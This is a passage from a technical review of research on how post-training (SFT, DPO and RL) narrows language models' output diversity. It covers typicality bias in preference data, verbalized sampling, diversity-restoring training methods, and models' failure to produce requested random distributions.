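This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, which gives only two points and could be explained by any number of differences between the models. Here there are six points, only the weights vary, and adding more of the same update pushes the answers further in the same direction, even beyond the released model.

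Tuning appeared to worsen Qwen2.5's TV by about 0.34 with the chat format, but by 0.26 with the prompt held fixed, so roughly a quarter of the original gap may have come from the format. For OLMo 2 after SFT, the two methods give nearly the same result (0.321 and 0.317).

The experiment is limited because the blended versions never existed during training. A model pushed past its released weights might also do badly just because it is damaged, though the rising probability of the top answer makes that less likely, since damage would more naturally scatter the answers. The first quarter of the update had no measurable effect on OLMo 2. The method also can't isolate which part of the update matters, since it combines all the post-training stages for Qwen2.5 and covers only SFT for OLMo 2.

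### Why the studies disagree about the stage

In Parikh's OLMo models, nearly all the change happens during SFT. In Jang and colleagues' OLMo 2 series, SFT adds 0.085 to the TV, DPO adds 0.090, and RL adds 0.031.

Surprisal measures how close a model's answers are to other models' answers, while TV measures how far they are from a requested distribution. This difference explains less than one might expect, because Parikh also measured the spread of each checkpoint's own answers, which doesn't depend on the panel of other models, and found that almost 90% of the loss of spread in OLMo 3.1 32B also came at SFT.

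The starting point probably matters more. Parikh's base models had no examples to follow and often missed the point of the question, so the measured effect of SFT includes teaching them to answer it. Jang and colleagues' base models had three examples and mostly answered as intended. On the readout that avoids this problem, SFT raised the favourite's share by 14 percentage points in OLMo 3.1 32B. DPO raised its share of the sampled answers by 4 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that SFT is still the larger step in that model, though by less than the surprisal scores imply.

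The remaining difference could come from the task or the models. Parikh tested OLMo 3 and 3.1, while Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, whose post-training used different data. Neither ran their test on the other's checkpoints.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives a reason to think the training data matters. The researchers studied the two main versions of OLMo 3 7B, Think and Instruct. Both go through SFT, DPO and RL, but Think learns to reason at length before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. The researchers collected 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing, and used the distance between the replies' vectors to measure how much they differed in meaning. The figures show the change in diversity as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

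| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think and Instruct thus lose variety at different points, even though they go through the same sequence of training methods. Think's SFT data consists of about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models, while Instruct's data comes from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the narrow data had already removed most of the variety from Think before DPO began, so DPO had little left to remove. They conclude that the make-up of the training data determines the loss of diversity. However, the comparison can't isolate the data as the cause, because Instruct's SFT also starts from a different model, the version of Think that has already been through SFT.

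Turning off Think's reasoning doesn't restore the variety, so the loss is in the weights and isn't caused by reasoning before answering. Some of the lost variety wasn't worth keeping, though. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, most of it consisted of incorrect programs, and less than a tenth of the drop remains when only correct ones are counted. On IFEval, which tests whether replies follow formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remains when only correct replies are counted.

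*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) places the change at DPO. The study drew ten answers to each of a set of factual questions, used a program to group the answers by the word pairs they share, and counted the questions on which all ten fell into one group. In a series of models built on Mistral 7B, this happened on 0.0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. The differences are statistically reliable but small, and the measure misses partial narrowing, because a question that goes from ten different answers to two is still not counted. The increase will therefore tend to appear at the last stage, even if an earlier stage did most of the narrowing. Liu's other measure, the average uncertainty about each next token, is less affected by this problem. It fell by 0.12 nats at SFT and by 0.28 at DPO, so DPO does seem to have done more in this series. The training recipe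 also matters. All ten answers fell into one group on only 0.5% of questions for Tülu 3 after all its stages, but on 28.5% for the finished Qwen3-14B.

The evidence for Tülu is less clear on longer texts. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to measure the average similarity of 50 replies at each stage. They conclude that the replies were already strikingly alike after SFT. That is a fair reading for OLMo 3 32B, where similarity was 0.812 after SFT and 0.837 after DPO, but in Tülu 3.1 8B it was 0.706 after SFT and 0.802 after DPO. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' re-analysis of the *Artificial Hivemind* data, replies to the same request that express different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72, so the Tülu replies may hardly have converged after SFT. Fortier and colleagues also give no base-model score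 on this scale, so their figures can't show how much SFT increased similarity.

DPO therefore made Tülu's longer replies more alike, but in Parikh's tests it left the one-word answers about as varied as before. This may be because DPO mainly standardised length, tone and layout, which affect a similarity score but don't apply to one-word replies. Nobody has tested this directly. Either way, the stage at which variety disappears isn't fixed, even within a single series of checkpoints.

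### Whether the base model already had the default

The probabilities suggest that post-training mostly strengthens answers the base model already favoured. Fortier and colleagues tested this in two other ways, both with metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

In one experiment, the researchers changed only the text before the metaphor, not the base models' weights. When the prompt just began a metaphor about time, the Llama 3.1 8B base model compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before it, as a chat assistant might begin, 87% of the model's metaphors were about a river. With the same opening, 85% of OLMo 3 7B's metaphors and 76% of Qwen3 8B's were about a thief. A few words typical of an assistant can therefore produce a default as strong as many in the census, without any post-training.

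The other experiment was a small SFT run on Llama 3.1 8B. The training set had 950 ordinary examples plus 30 metaphors. The metaphors showed the model the form of the answer but included none of the five topics and none of the comparisons it might make about them. This training was enough to produce favourite comparisons for most topics: river for time, photograph for nostalgia, shadow for doubt. On average, the most common comparison made up 39% of the answers.

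Fortier and colleagues then repeated the training with one extra metaphor per topic, and worded their requests for metaphors exactly as in training. When the extra metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison's average share rose to 69%. When it used a comparison that had previously ranked sixth, that comparison's share ended up between 1% and 12%. When it compared the topic to food ("Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon"), the model never repeated it and mostly kept to the comparisons it had used most before.

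From this they conclude that SFT can amplify a default but not introduce one. That is too strong, because in their own follow-up the model learned to call time a sandwich when the training set contained five to seven copies of the metaphor. A safer conclusion is that a default needs very little training data if it fits the base model's existing probabilities, and more if it doesn't. Commercial SFT sets run to millions of examples, so a phrase can easily occur more than seven times, though it would also compete with far more examples.

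A base model also doesn't have one fixed default. The OLMo 3 7B base model most often called time a thief, but after SFT, the same model called it a river in the samples that Fortier and colleagues print. Changing the worked examples in a base model's prompt also changed its answers. When the examples were three well-known metaphors, 82% of the answers were about a river, compared with 27% after three less conventional ones.

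Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, measured this dependence on wording. They gave OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B fifteen requests for a random choice, such as a digit, a die roll or a prime number under 50. They began each reply with one of 100 openings, from "The number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers after each. In the base models, the opening made a large difference. When asked for a digit, a model answered mostly 7 after one opening and mostly 1 after another. After SFT, all 100 openings gave nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled one the base model had produced after one of the openings. DPO and RL then moved more probability onto the options that were already most likely.

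This fits Jang and colleagues' OLMo 2 results, in which the spread of answers kept narrowing after SFT. It also separates two changes that a test with a single wording would mix together. SFT makes the spread of answers the same however the reply begins, and the later stages narrow that spread.

The claim that SFT selects an existing distribution needs some caution, however. Samanta and colleagues chose the matching base distribution from 100 candidates after seeing the SFT results, which made a fairly close match easier to find. They describe predicting the matching distribution in advance as an open problem. The pattern also partly failed for numbers from 1 to 500, where the later stages didn't concentrate probability on the expected options.

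The experiments suggest that, for ordinary categories such as trees and tools, post-training strengthens a default the base model already has rather than creating a new one. But a base model has many possible defaults, and post-training affects which one every user sees. "Serendipity" in OLMo 3.1 32B is the best candidate for a default that post-training came close to creating.

### Training that widens the answers again

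Later training can reverse some of the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues' Instruct model started from the narrowed Think model and, during SFT on broader data, regained a median of 40% of the diversity that Think's SFT had removed. Versions of OLMo 3 7B that went straight from the base model to RL kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. However, they answered only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think, so an assistant built that way would be more varied partly because it was wrong more often.

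The clearest case in a commercial model comes from two DeepSeek releases in the census that share a base model, v3-0324 and the later, far less conventional v3.2. In 35 of the 96 categories, v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times, while v3.2 did so in only 7. Asked for a language, v3.2 sometimes replied "Esperanto" or "Swahili". The gap between the two shrinks from 1.62 bits to 0.55 at temperature zero, so the later training mostly flattened the probabilities, although it also changed the most common answer in 40 categories.

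Parikh can't tell whether the continued training or the new RL recipe caused the difference. Model-written training data doesn't explain it, because both versions learned from the output of reasoning models.

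## How preference data favours the typical answer

Checkpoints show that preference training often narrows a model's answers, but not why. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that when raters are asked which of two answers is better, they favour the more common one. One of their main examples is the request "Tell me a joke about coffee". Many jokes would satisfy it and few are clearly better than the rest, so even a slight preference for familiar jokes could determine which one a model learns to tell.

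Zhang and colleagues call this taste typicality bias, and they base the idea on older research in psychology. People tend to like things more after seeing them often, and they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better written. They also examine a claim less critically when it fits what they already believe. None of that research was about rating chatbots, so the team looked for the bias in the data that developers use for preference training.

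### Testing the ratings for a taste for the familiar

Their main test used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each reply's correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured how typical a reply was by its probability under a base model, which is trained only to predict text. They did this with two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

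They then estimated how well the difference in typicality predicted which reply had the higher helpfulness rating. They call the strength of this effect α, where zero means that typicality made no difference. It was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. For each standard deviation by which one reply was more typical than the other, its odds of being rated more helpful rose by 42% to 47%. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

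The ratings favour typical text, but equally correct replies can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised reply may be both more useful to a reader and more probable under a base model, so part of the measured α could reflect real quality.

A broader check covered four more preference datasets and five other base models, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred reply was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the preferred replies may have been more probable because they were better. GPT-4 rated the replies in one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, so that dataset isn't evidence about human taste, though a model trained on it would still learn whatever bias it contains.

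### From a slight bias to a single joke

The mathematics of preference training shows how even a bias this small could make a model tell the same joke every time.

Fix a prompt x, and let y stand for a possible reply. Zhang and colleagues write the reward that training learns from the raters as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the reply's true quality, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the reply under the reference model, the model that training starts from. The last term, ε(x), is noise that depends only on the prompt. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good replies gets a higher reward.

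Training doesn't simply maximise this reward. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, because a model that chased reward alone could drift into nonsense that happened to score well. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, multiplied by a number β that sets its strength. With the prompt left out of the notation, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

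Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all possible replies. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the steps. The probabilities must sum to 1, so a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier) enforces that condition. At the maximum, a small change in any π(y) makes no difference, which gives

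r(y) − β (log [π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and folding everything that is the same for all replies into one constant of proportionality, gives the best possible model:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

Training thus takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The reward contains α log π_ref(y), and exp(α log π_ref(y) ÷ β) is just π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The noise term is the same for every reply to the prompt, so it drops out. The result is

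π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) ÷ β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Equally good replies have the same r_true factor, so it drops out too. This leaves the reference probability raised to a power above 1, which increases large probabilities at the expense of small ones.

Suppose the reference model knows four equally good coffee jokes, and that α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, so that γ is 4.

| Joke | Probability before | Raised to the fourth power | Probability after |
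|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.0256 | 72% |
| B | 30% | 0.0081 | 23% |
| C | 20% | 0.0016 | 5% |
| D | 10% | 0.0001 | 0.3% |

Joke A was four times as likely as joke D and is now 256 times as likely, although no rater thought it funnier. Training has changed the probabilities of these four jokes as much as lowering the temperature to 0.25 would, but the change is built into the weights. The size of the effect depends on the ratio of α to β. With the same bias and a penalty of 0.6, γ would be only 1.5 and joke A would rise to about 47%.

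The measured α of about 0.6 can't be used directly in this formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, whereas the HelpSteer estimate uses the average per token. The data support a positive α, and therefore some sharpening, but they don't show how much.

The derivation also assumes that the reference model is the same model used to measure typicality. Preference training usually starts from a model that has already had SFT, while Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models. If the two models differ, the optimum multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β, which still favours answers that were likely under the base model. The bias would then strengthen "oak", which the base models in Parikh's tests already favoured. It would work against "serendipity", which the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never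 produced and which became rarer in OLMo 3.1 32B's answers after preference training.

### A single peak without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same solution but assume nothing about the raters. They ask what the optimum looks like for an ordinary reward R. For any two replies, the constant of proportionality cancels, which leaves

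log [π*(y₁) ÷ π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) ÷ π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] ÷ β

If two jokes are equally likely under the reference model, only the last term matters, and a small β makes that term very large. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring joke about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward model gives almost every joke a slightly different score, so the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the top scorer, even if the differences in score are meaningless.

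When a program instead marks answers simply as right or wrong, as in much training on mathematics, all correct answers have the same reward. The last term is then zero, so correct answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A correct answer that was rare before training stays rare relative to the common one, however good it is. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of single-peaked models too, although it only preserves an existing imbalance.

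The two accounts predict different outcomes for equally good answers. With a fair reward, the four jokes in the table would stay at 40, 30, 20 and 10%, whereas typicality bias changes them to 72, 23, 5 and 0.3%. When rewards differ, typicality bias favours the reference model's most likely joke, while a weak penalty favours the highest-scoring one, which may be obscure. At a β of 0.001, joke D would become as likely as joke A if its reward were only 0.0014 higher.

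Both effects can operate in the same training run, because typicality bias is one source of reward differences. Putting Zhang and colleagues' biased reward into the ratio formula gives a term for typicality, multiplied by γ, and a term for true quality, divided by β. This shows a weakness in the typicality argument, which relies on many replies being tied on true quality. Zhang and colleagues say that approximate ties are enough, but when β is very small, tiny differences in quality matter as much as typicality does.

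GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reply with either 1 or 2 at random, and gave both numbers the full reward. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which had been more likely before training. The formula alone doesn't predict this unless the model hardly ever said 2 to begin with. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards one answer to the aim of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. A model can therefore stop giving an answer during training, even if the theoretical optimum would keep it.

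Neither explanation covers SFT, which uses no ratings or rewards. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on the 70B version of Tülu 3, the variety score for poems was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Most of the drop came during SFT, and preference training then roughly halved the variety that remained.

### Asking for a distribution

If a model has settled on one joke, a user might still get variety through verbalized sampling, which asks for several responses in a single reply. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the system prompt tells the model to answer each request with five responses sampled at random from the full range of possibilities, each with a numerical probability. The user then asks for a joke about coffee as usual.

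Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for five jokes with their probabilities still gives its most typical reply, but that reply is a list. A model that returns the same joke every time may also return the same list, but the user still gets five different jokes. A plain request for five jokes has this advantage too. They argue that stating probabilities has a further benefit, because a person who draws from a plain list has to treat every item as equally likely, whereas stated probabilities could reproduce those the base model learned.

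Their proof shows only that a list with probabilities can contain the base model's distribution. To test whether a model will write the right probabilities, they used the names of US states. They averaged the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated in ten replies and compared them with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. The KL divergence was 0.12, a close match. When asked directly for one state, the model kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

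The main experiments used models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. For creative writing, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 replies to each of 100 prompts per task. They scored variety as 100 minus the average percentage similarity between the replies' vectors. For factual questions with at least 20 valid answers, they collected 100 replies and measured the share of valid answers that appeared. They also had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each method, trained small models on those problems, and tested the small models on established ones.

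| Task and measure | One reply at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, variety score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, variety score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, variety score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Factual questions, valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Factual questions, replies that were correct | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics, accuracy after training | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% |

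Verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. Adding an instruction to think step by step made poems more varied still, with a variety score of 25.8. Asking for responses with probabilities below a stated limit, such as 0.01, also increased variety, and raising the temperature increased it further.

Verbalized sampling also helped in simulated conversations in which one speaker tries to persuade the other to give money to a charity. It brought the simulated listeners' donations closer to those people made in the original experiment. GPT-4.1 did about as well on this as a small model trained on the human conversations. The simulated listeners still used more complex language than people did.

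Greater variety sometimes came with lower quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the writing, on a scale where poems typically scored in the 60s. The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality by 4.3 points in the smaller models and 2.7 in the larger ones, while the plain list lowered it by 2.2 and 1.1 points. The step-by-step version of verbalized sampling avoided most of the loss in smaller models and slightly improved quality in larger ones. Zhang and colleagues also report no loss on tests of commonsense reasoning and safety.

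Larger models gained more variety. With the basic version, the score rose by 9.6 points in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 6.4 in their smaller counterparts. However, the gain from a plain list also grew with model size, from 1.7 to 4.4 points, so the trend isn't specific to stated probabilities. Larger models may be better at writing lists of things that differ.

On Tülu 3, the variety score stayed at about 30% from SFT onwards with verbalized sampling, while it fell to 10.8% after DPO with direct requests. Preference training had therefore made the other poems unlikely as a first reply, but the model could still produce them when asked differently.

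### Comparisons with a plain list

The results in the table suggest that most of the benefit comes from asking for a list. For jokes, a plain list accounts for 28.8 of the 32.5 points that verbalized sampling adds to the variety score. For factual questions it accounts for 54 of the 57 percentage points, and for stories around three-fifths of the gain. These scores depend only on the texts in the lists, so asking for probabilities can raise them only by changing what the model writes.

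Human judges saw a clearer benefit from verbalized sampling in stories than in jokes. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 people per task to rate how different two replies were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Stories scored 2.74 with direct requests, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities. For jokes, the plain list raised the score from 1.83 to 2.93, and asking for probabilities added only 0.08. The study covered just ten topics per task.

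Independent comparisons from 2026 found less benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage, which credits each distinct answer in a set according to its quality. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as countries in North America, 50 answers from GPT-4o covered 90% of the possibilities when the prompt asked for a list of them all, and 84% when it also asked for probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B covered 89% without probabilities and 90% with them. On open-ended requests, both models did better with the plain list.

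The wording also mattered. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama the original system prompt for verbalized sampling, coverage on the simple questions was 79%, against 72% for a plain list in a similar format. So probabilities can help, but here both versions did worse than a simple request to list every answer.

Lists have drawbacks, with or without probabilities. Across the 18 models in Liu and colleagues' study, the average number of distinct answers in a set of 50 rose from 13.7 with single requests to 27.8 with lists, but the average quality score from their reward model fell from 4.9 to 3.7. In a second set of prompts, answers in lists were about a third as long as single ones. Answers near the end of a list were also worse than those near the beginning. A user who wants one good joke may therefore do better with a single request, even if the joke is a familiar one.

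In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They measured variety only among replies that were at least nearly as good as those from direct requests. A plain list often beat every existing method they tried, including verbalized sampling. They suggest that their results differ from the original ones because they tuned the number of replies per list and collected up to 512 replies per prompt, whereas earlier studies had collected around 8 to 32.

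Their own method takes the use of lists further. When asked for a story about a dog, the model first identifies the choices that will shape the story, such as the setting and the dog's role. It then lists options for the first choice, and ordinary software picks one at random. This repeats for each remaining choice, with the earlier picks in the model's context, and then the model writes the story. The randomness comes from outside the model, so the method adds variety even at temperature zero. For open-ended chat with Opus 4.8, about 55 replies produced this way were as varied as 256 from plain lists, and about 12 were as varied as 256 from verbalized sampling.

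Geng and colleagues have an interest in showing that their method beats the others, although the strong result for plain lists doesn't depend on it. Their comparison also counts finished replies, but their method requires the model to write several lists and a plan before each one. Verbalized sampling has a milder form of the same problem, since five jokes take longer to write than one.

Some independent evidence supports asking for probabilities when the user wants the distribution itself. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared repeated requests for one travel destination with a single request for a distribution over destinations. The repeated requests gave almost no spread, even at temperature 1, while the distribution contained 34 or 35 destinations and was about as spread out as 16 to 19 equally likely ones. Such a distribution is useful for simulating a population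 of travellers if the stated probabilities are realistic, but the number of destinations can't show whether they are.

List length also matters. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a list of random numbers from 1 to 5, lists of one were as lopsided as ordinary single answers, but lists of five matched the target almost exactly. This fits the view that variety comes from having earlier items in the context, not from special wording about probability.

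### Changing the training instead of the prompt

Prompts don't change the default for people who don't use them, but developers could correct the reward instead. GX-Chen and colleagues list several earlier attempts, such as explicitly rewarding diversity, selecting more varied training data, and giving bonuses for answers the model has rarely tried. Their own method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), uses the ratio formula to calculate how large a bonus a rare answer needs.

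The method first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers above it, the one most likely under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Jokes A and D in the earlier table have probabilities of 40% and 10%. With a β of 0.1, joke D's reward becomes joke A's plus 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. At the optimum, that bonus multiplies joke D's probability by exactly four, so the two jokes become equally likely. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward, so rare nonsense gets no bonus.

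In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both about equally often. The results for open-ended writing are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests from real users and compared MARA with two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO. They tried MARA with the reverse and forward versions of the KL penalty, which measure the distance between the trained model and the reference model in opposite directions.

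| Model | Quality, from a separate reward model | Distinct kinds of reply | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward version produced more distinct kinds of reply and had the highest quality score. But that count has a standard error of about 0.25 for each model, so the lead over GRPO could partly be chance. The replies also didn't become more different in meaning. MARA treats every answer above the threshold as equally good, which works better for tasks with a clear test of correctness than for jokes, where a developer has to choose the threshold.

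*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different correction, inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the probability the model currently gives that answer. A rare answer therefore gets a larger reward when it appears, and training shifts the probabilities until they are proportional to the original rewards. Two equally good jokes would become equally likely, and a joke with twice the reward would be twice as likely, rather than 10⁴³ times. Developers would then no longer need the KL penalty to prevent collapse and could use it just to keep the model close to its starting point.

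Another approach repairs a finished model without retraining it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces a block of these layers in a post-trained model with the original layers from its base model. On open-ended factual questions, the resulting model gave more varied answers than the post-trained model in all three model families tested, and most answers remained correct. Restoring the same number of layers at the beginning or end of the stack worked less well. The advantage persisted when the prompt also asked for verbalized sampling, so the two methods can be combined.

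Developers can also train a model to draw answers with stated probabilities. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested this training on types of distribution the model hadn't seen. On a measure based on total variation distance, where lower is better, the median improvement was 0.176 when the prompt listed the possible outcomes and 0.135 when it didn't. In an earlier check on one unfamiliar type, without a list of outcomes, the distance fell only from 0.625 to 0.614, and the share of valid answers dropped from 64% to 40%. The training therefore carries over to new distributions mainly when the model can tell which answers are possible, which is much harder for a joke about coffee than for a die roll.

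## Random numbers and stated probabilities

Random numbers make a clearer test than jokes about coffee, because the correct frequencies are known. A model that picks fairly from 1 to 100 should give each number in 1% of its replies. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023) reported early tests of this kind on Meta's LLaMA models. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, was further from uniform than LLaMA itself, and adding examples to the prompt usually helped.

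Jang and colleagues tried to use instructions to stop models from defaulting to single answers. Most of their experiments use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at temperature 1, with 200 separate calls for each version of a prompt. When they asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. Only 15 different numbers appeared, whereas 200 fair draws would produce about 87. When asked for one from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. Its decimals between 0 and 1 clustered around 0.55, and all fell between 0.27 and 0.76.

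### Forbidding the favourite number

Jang and colleagues then added the instruction "Do not pick 42". GPT-4o avoided 42 in all 200 calls, but gave 37 in 52% of them. When they banned 7 from the range 1 to 10, the model gave 3 in 71% of calls. In both cases a new default replaced the old one, much as models name durian when asked for an unusual fruit.

The bans added some variety. The most common answer's share of replies fell by about 26 percentage points in both cases, and by 31 points when Jang and colleagues banned G, the model's most common letter. K then became the most common letter, with only 16% of replies, and 22 of the 25 permitted letters appeared. With 42 banned, however, 79 of the 99 permitted numbers never appeared, so the ban brought the model hardly any closer to a fair draw.

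### Asking for 70% and 30%

Other prompts stated the probability each answer should have. When told to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When Jang and colleagues swapped the probabilities, it answered B in all 200.

The swap shows that the instruction affects the model's answer. With no probabilities in the prompt, the model always answered A, so the 70% attached to B must have changed the answer. But the model responded as it would have to "answer B", treating a description of how its answers should vary as an instruction to give one answer.

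Always giving the more likely answer can be reasonable for a single reply. Suppose someone draws A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and marks a reply correct if it matches the draw. A model that always answers A will be right 70% of the time, while one that answers A in 70% of calls and B in the rest will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Jang and colleagues point out that training that rewards each answer separately favours repeating the best one.

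They repeated the tests on five other model families. The last two columns give the share of the most common answer when the prompt asked for 70/30 and for 50/30/20.

| Model | Favourite from 1 to 100 | Its share | Different numbers given | Top answer, 70/30 request | Top answer, 50/30/20 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 | 77% | 95% |
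| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 | 83% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 | 99% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 | 99% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 comes fairly close to the requested 70/30 split and favors a single number much less than the other models do, so a default as rigid as GPT-4o's isn't inevitable. Yet its answers to the 50/30/20 request are almost as uniform as GPT-4o's. Jang and colleagues report results for the ban on 42 only for GPT-4o.

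*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 1,000 separate calls per target distribution. On a 70/30 target, seven of the models were off by about 30 percentage points, as they would be if they always gave the more likely outcome. Ten of the 11 failed a statistical test on all 15 distributions, which ranged from coin flips to bell curves, and the other passed on only one. With 1,000 replies, a model can fail such a test even when its errors are small, so the number of failures is weak evidence of how large the errors were.

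The errors were large in some practical tasks, however. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write medical multiple-choice questions and to place the correct answer at A, B, C or D at random. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 55% of questions and at A in 4.5%. They also asked for descriptions of people for an image generator, with stated shares for each ethnic group. The target for Hispanic people was 20%, but none of GPT-4o's 1,000 descriptions was of a Hispanic person. In Llama 3.3's descriptions, 96% of people wore green coats, although the prompt specified seven colours in equal shares.

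Newer models do no better when an opponent can exploit predictable choices. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers on each call, choosing each server with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. If the models did this, an attack on any one server would succeed 75% of the time. An attacker who knew which server each model inspected least would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

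### Why a higher temperature does not help

At temperature 1, a 70/30 split between two answers requires a gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85 nats, between their logits. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured a gap of 14.75 nats, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Without the request the gap was 6.5 nats, so asking for B 30% of the time made B thousands of times less likely.

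Shrinking that gap to 0.85 nats would take a temperature of 14.75 ÷ 0.85, or about 17. OpenAI's maximum is 2, and at that temperature A is still about 1,600 times as likely as B.

Even if the software allowed a temperature of 17, other tokens would together become far more likely than the two answers. Suppose 100,000 other tokens have logits 30 nats below A's. At temperature 1, they are too unlikely to matter. At 17, each is about a sixth as likely as A, so together they are more than 10,000 times as likely as A and B combined, and the model would produce gibberish. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 10 on open models. The numbers still failed the statistical tests, and more replies broke the requested format or contained absurdly large values.

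Raising the temperature brings two answers closer to equal probability when the gap between their log-probabilities is smaller. GPT-4o answered heads 85% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.8 nats. A temperature of 2 would lower that share to about 71%, but no temperature setting would bring it to 50%.

### Eight requests for a sample and two for a description

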